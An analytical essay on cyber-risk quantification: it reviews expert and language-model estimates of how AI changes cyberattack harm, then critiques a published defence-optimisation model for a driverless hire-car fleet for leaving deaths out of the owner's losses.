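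Murray and colleagues measure harm only in US dollars, choosing a single unit for simplicity and consistency. They note that cyberattacks can kill, especially attacks on critical infrastructure, and two of their scenarios involve sabotage of such infrastructure. But they give no count of deaths, so readers cannot recalculate the totals with a different value per death.

For one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each part of the risk. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. For each figure they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round.

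The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than for probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. The difference between quantities and probabilities may arise partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while damage has no upper limit. Impact is still among the things experts agree on least, and an analyst who asks only one expert for a damage figure will not see how much it depends on the choice of expert.

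Because this process takes weeks or months, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce estimates for the other eight scenarios in the roles of five security experts. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The estimates from the five roles also varied less than those from the human experts, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they all came from the same model.

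The shape of a range can affect the result as much as the best guess. In two scenarios, the model's estimates implied that attacks would do less harm with the AI available in 2025 than with no AI. The team suggests this happened because the estimates treated AI tools as a hindrance to skilled attackers, and because the ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. For example, if the most likely loss is $2 million, the minimum $1 million and the maximum $21 million, the mean is $5 million under the PERT formula, which the study uses for quantities. Lowering the maximum to $3 million reduces the mean to $2 million, although the most likely loss is the same.

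The team also tested how much each of its four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) contributed to the uncertainty, by measuring how far the whole distribution of results shifts when that factor becomes known. All four contributed similarly, so better data on damage alone would leave much of the uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the results for comparisons, such as which defences deserve priority. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average harm and may miss rare, extreme losses, which the team would prefer to model separately. The study's "state of the art" was an AI system that could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Newer models score higher on both, so the results labelled as current describe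 the situation in 2025.

### Multiplying estimates or asking for the total

In an online discussion of the work, a critic argued that multiplying so many guesses may be less informative than asking experts directly how much damage they expect. Experts who answer directly can consider things the formula leaves out. For example, attackers may attack more often once an attack proves profitable, and defenders may spend more once their losses grow. The critic also warned that experts might agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, and the formula would hide that disagreement.

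Errors in individual factors can compound. If each of four factors is 50% too high, their product is about five times its true value. Independent errors partly cancel, but errors with a common cause, such as a general overestimate of AI capabilities, do not.

The authors replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked for a total may each imagine a different attack. Separate numbers also show where the risk comes from and exactly where experts disagree. But they conceded that they don't know whether the gain from easier questions remains once the answers are multiplied together. The earlier methodology paper by Murray and colleagues also acknowledges that splitting a question too finely may leave out routes to harm that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall answer.

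That paper also reports a small test of whether separate numbers are easy to check. The team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This supports writing the parts down, but the test used only one reviewer and did not include damage figures, which are harder to judge.

An operator can use both methods by having an analyst ask experts to estimate the total before showing them the formula's result. If the warehouse model gives €198,000 a year and most experts answer about €1 million, the analyst should look for a loss missing from the model, such as customers who leave after an accident. The experts may also be wrong.

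The direct question should ask for money and deaths separately, so that others can recalculate the total at a different value per death.

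## A worked case: attacks on a fleet of driverless hire cars

Camacho and colleagues built a complete risk model for a company that rents out driverless cars and wants to protect them better. The model simulates a year of attacks, adds up the company's losses in euros and searches for the best set of defences within a budget. A supplement lists the inputs, so readers can check the results and work out how they would change if the company counted deaths.

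The figures below come from the January 2024 preprint. The MaRDI portal's list of one author's publications, *D. Ríos Insua*, includes a journal version dated October 2025 in *International Transactions in Operational Research*, and the figures in that version may differ. The case simplifies a real one. Its inputs come from public sources and two experts on the team, one in cybersecurity and one in financial planning.

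### The cars and their attackers

The model divides the car's systems into three blocks. The perception block uses radar, lidar and messages from other vehicles to locate the car relative to pedestrians and obstacles. The location block uses GPS to work out where the car is on the map. Attackers can reach either block from outside. An attack that gets into one may spread to the decision block, which predicts what nearby obstacles will do and sets the car's speed and direction.

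Two kinds of attack do not target this company specifically. In a denial-of-service attack, infected roadside equipment locks customers out of their cars and the attackers demand a ransom. In a supply-chain attack, a rogue update puts a car out of action. The other attacks come from a terrorist group that wants notoriety and a criminal gang that wants to sell customer records. Both can carry out evasion attacks, for example by altering traffic signs, and the terrorists can also jam wireless signals.

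| Attack | Attempts per year | Chance of breaking into an undefended outer block |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 32 | 90% |
| Supply chain | 2.75 | 92% |
| Terrorist group | 4, shared with two rival companies | 96% by evasion, about 70% by jamming |
| Criminal gang | 3, shared with two rival companies | About 75% |

The first row needs the most caution because its figure of 32 attacks a year is based on how many US transport organisations reported denial-of-service attacks in 2022. The model therefore applies a count for a national industry to one company. With the model's other inputs, these attacks cost the undefended owner about €760,000 a year on average, most of its expected loss. At one attack a year, they would cost about €24,000.

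The supply-chain rate has a similar weakness. It comes from accidents involving one brand's driver-assistance system, on the assumption that attackers could exploit the same flaw about as often.

### One simulated year

The computer first draws the number of attacks of each type. For each attack by the terrorists or the gang, it also simulates which company they choose, using the same method as the earlier model of a document-management firm.

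It then draws the block where the attack enters, whether the defences there hold, and whether the attack spreads to the decision block. If the attack succeeds, the owner can suffer three kinds of loss:

- financial loss, mainly from stolen information, which the model counts once per attack
- equipment damage, which it adds up over the affected blocks
- downtime, for which it takes the longest outage among the blocks and charges €100 an hour.

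Suppose the terrorists fool the perception block of an undefended car and the attack spreads to the decision block. The average financial loss is €24,000. Equipment damage averages €12,000 in the perception block and €18,000 in the decision block, but the basic insurance policy pays 65% of this damage, which leaves the owner with €10,500. The outages average 60 hours for the perception block and 90 hours for the decision block, so downtime costs about €9,000. The attack costs the owner roughly €43,500 in total.

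Simulating the year 10,000 times gives a distribution of annual losses. With only the basic insurance, every simulated year has some loss, the 95% value at risk (VaR) is €1.32 million, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is €1.498 million.

### The best defences for €3,400

The owner can spend up to €3,400 on three defences and an insurance policy:

| Defence | Cost | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
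| Firewall and internet gateway | €1,250 | Jamming, denial of service, supply-chain attacks |
| Module that makes the trained models harder to fool | €300 | Evasion, supply-chain attacks |
| Patching, intrusion detection and vulnerability scanning | €1,750 | Jamming, denial of service, supply-chain attacks |

The law in the example requires at least the basic policy, which costs €600 without any of these defences and €150 with all three. A fuller policy pays 70% of both equipment damage and downtime, and costs €1,000 to €1,800. Three defences and two policies make 16 combinations, of which 12 fit the budget.

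Camacho and colleagues compare them by expected utility, which lets the owner give extra weight to very bad years. The utility of a year is

u = 1 − e^(ρ × (loss + cost of defences)),

where a larger ρ means a more cautious owner. They set ρ at 10⁻⁷, which makes the owner almost indifferent to risk. A €100,000 loss then counts 2.005 times as much as a €50,000 loss. At 10⁻⁴ it would count 149 times as much.

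| Set of defences | Cost | Expected annual loss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic insurance, module, patching | €2,300 | €22,835 | −0.0025 |
| Fuller insurance, firewall, module | €2,950 | €43,919 | −0.0047 |
| Basic insurance, firewall, module | €1,800 | €48,186 | −0.0050 |

The first set, the best of the 12, cuts the VaR from €1.32 million to €59,520 and the CVaR to €72,756. With it, 17.4% of years have no loss.

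That improvement of more than 95% depends on very effective defences. Patching cuts a denial-of-service attack's chance of breaking in from about 90% to 5%, and the €300 module cuts the terrorists' chance of fooling the perception block from 96% to 2.5%. Camacho and colleagues reproduce test results for a handwritten-digit classifier in which, at one attack strength, the defences cut the error rate only from about 13% to 7%. A defence for road signs may do better or worse, so an owner should ask for test results on its own perception model before relying on the 2.5% figure.

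### Deaths on the attacker's side only

The terrorists' notoriety is the financial harm they expect to cause plus €6 million for each death they expect, a figure based on an estimate of the value of a statistical life for Spain. They expect a successful evasion attack on the undefended fleet to cause €24,000 of financial harm and 25 deaths. The deaths add €150 million to their notoriety.

The owner's loss from the same attack is only about €43,500, because none of the three kinds of loss includes deaths. A successful denial-of-service attack that reaches the decision block stops customers from opening their cars and costs the owner about €26,400. Two such incidents are therefore more serious on the owner's scale than an attack that its perpetrators expect to kill 25 people.

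An owner that cares only about its own money should object to this too. Camacho and colleagues mention uncertain legal liability under financial losses, but even if the whole €24,000 were compensation, that would be €960 per death, a tiny fraction of the average US jury award for a wrongful death.

The terrorists may be wrong about how many people they would kill, and a model can reasonably give an attacker and an owner different beliefs. But the owner in this model has no estimate of deaths, so its losses would be the same whether the true number were zero or 100.

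Deaths do affect the owner's losses indirectly, because they determine which company the terrorists attack. The terrorists' utility is

e^(h × (notoriety − expected cost of being caught))

if the attack succeeds, with h between 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. One more expected death adds €6 million to notoriety and so multiplies the utility by at least e⁶, or about 400. The expected cost of being caught is only a few hundred euros. The terrorists therefore nearly always choose the target where they expect the most deaths, even if success is much less likely there.

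With the best set in place, the terrorists expect a successful evasion attack on the fleet to kill five people and a successful jamming attack to kill ten. They expect an evasion attack on either rival to kill 22.5 on average. On these inputs, they would choose this fleet in well under 1% of cases.

Much of the protection against terrorism therefore comes from sending the attackers elsewhere. The terrorists forecast that an attempted evasion attack would kill 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 people on average if aimed at the undefended fleet, and 0.5 × 22.5 = 11.25 if aimed at a rival. If the owner's defences move the attack to a rival, 60% of the expected deaths remain, even though the owner's accounts show almost the whole risk disappearing.

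### A firewall that is €50 over budget

Camacho and colleagues' inputs allow a rough estimate of how many deaths each set of defences would prevent, though they do not calculate this themselves. For an attack on one outer block, the table shows the terrorists' chance of success multiplied by the number of deaths they expect if they succeed. Every row includes the basic insurance.

| Defences | Cost | Expected deaths per jamming attempt | Expected deaths per evasion attempt |
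|---|---|---|---|
| None | €600 | 0.60 × 20 = 12 | 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 |
| Firewall, module | €1,800 | 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 |
| Module, patching (the best set) | €2,300 | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 |
| Firewall, patching | €3,250 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 | 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 |
| All three | €3,450 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 |

The best set of controls within the budget still looks like the right choice when deaths are included in the losses. The firewall with patching does better against jamming but leaves the trained models exposed, and the terrorists could switch to evasion.

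Outside the budget, the picture changes. Adding the firewall to the best set raises the total by €1,150, since insurance becomes €100 cheaper, and takes it €50 over the limit. It also cuts the expected deaths per jamming attempt from 2.5 to 0.25. At €6 million per death, that is worth

(2.5 − 0.25) × €6 million = €13.5 million per attempt.

If the terrorists jam both outer blocks at once, the expected deaths fall from 3.5 to 0.75, which is worth €16.5 million.

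These sums depend heavily on whose beliefs the analyst uses. The terrorists think that jamming has a 25% chance of success against the best set, but the chance of breaking into the perception block is only 5% on the owner's side of the model. Adding the firewall lowers the terrorists' figure to 5% and the owner's to 4.2%. If the analyst combines the terrorists' death tolls with the owner's chances of success, the firewall cuts expected deaths per attempt from 0.5 to 0.21, which is worth about €1.75 million. The death tolls in both versions come from the assumed beliefs of an imaginary attacker, so neither version is a forecast for a real fleet.

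The firewall may be worth buying even if deaths are left out of the valuation. With the best set, about 1.5 denial-of-service attacks a year succeed, each costing €13,900. Adding the firewall reduces this to about 1.2 a year, each costing €10,700. The owner's own losses from these attacks fall by roughly €8,600 a year, several times the extra €1,150. On this reading, the main mistake is the fixed budget, which even an owner that only wanted to save money should raise.

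That conclusion depends on whether the prices are per car or for the whole fleet. The supplement prices insurance per car but doesn't specify which applies to the other costs and the budget. If all the costs are per car, the losses are for the whole fleet, and the fleet has 200 cars, the firewall would add €230,000 a year to costs and save the owner only €8,600. An owner that ignores deaths would then reject it.

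Counting deaths could reverse that decision. At €13.5 million per attempt, the firewall would be worth its price if the fleet faced at least one jamming attempt every 61 years. At €1.75 million, the fleet would have to face at least one every eight years. Attempts could well be rarer than either, because the best set already pushes the terrorists strongly towards rivals. The owner would need to know the size of its fleet and the frequency of attempts before deciding, but because the loss leaves out deaths, the owner has no reason to ask about jamming attempts in particular.

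### Why the sensitivity test could not find the problem

Camacho and colleagues tested whether the best set depends on the owner's attitude to risk. They varied ρ from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. The same set came first every time, though the second and third swapped places once ρ exceeded 10⁻⁴. They describe this as a sign that the answer is robust.

It is evidence of robustness to one assumption, the value of ρ. Changing ρ changes how much worse a €100,000 year is than a €50,000 year, but not which losses are counted in either year. Two years that each cost the owner €43,500, one with no deaths and one with 25, have the same utility at every value of ρ from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, because deaths are not in the formula.

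The upper part of the range is also less informative than it looks. The financial losses follow gamma distributions, whose tails shrink exponentially. When ρ is as high as 10⁻³, the penalty for large losses grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the true expected utility is minus infinity for every set within the budget. A simulation still produces a finite estimate, but it mostly reflects the worst of the 10,000 simulated years.

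Varying the value per death, starting from zero as in the published model, could show whether the omission matters. If the preferred set or budget changes at €2 million or €6 million, the owner's decision depends on leaving deaths out.

### Repairing the model

The existing framework can accommodate the repair. The tree of objectives in the same paper already has a branch for deaths, and the general method lets the user combine any number of impacts with chosen weights. In *Modelos matemáticos para la gestión de la ciberseguridad*, Ríos Insua and Camacho attribute a patient's death to a 2020 cyberattack on the university hospital in Düsseldorf. The attack forced an ambulance to take the critically ill patient to another hospital more than 30 km away. German prosecutors later concluded that they could not prove the delay had caused the death, which shows how hard such deaths can be to attribute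 even after an investigation.

For the hire cars, the analyst would add deaths as a fourth impact, with an average number for each type of successful attack and each set of defences. The total would become

loss = financial + equipment + downtime + (value per death × deaths).

The owner should estimate the averages from traffic speeds, crash data and tests of how the cars behave when an attack succeeds. Using the terrorists' figure of 25 would make the owner's forecast reflect their ambitions. Serious injuries also need an entry. An analysis of the owner's losses alone would use expected legal payments instead of the value per death.

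The parameter for the owner's attitude to risk, ρ, also needs a new value. With ρ at 10⁻⁷, a €150 million loss counts about 31 million times as much as a €1 million loss, although it is only 150 times as large. An owner who was almost indifferent to risk would now care only about the worst attack. Lowering ρ to 10⁻⁹ reduces the multiple to about 162.

An owner that does not want to price deaths could instead set a limit, such as at most one expected death per attempted attack on one outer block. On the terrorists' forecasts, only the set with all three defences meets this limit, and it costs at least €3,450. That exceeds the budget, so the owner would have to change either the limit or the budget.

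Deaths in rivals' cars are harder to include. The model holds the rivals' defences fixed because the owner knows little about them, so it cannot show what would happen if all three companies improved their protection together. A regulator would need a model that can, since a defence that only moves an attack to another company's passengers may be worth much less to the public than to its buyer.
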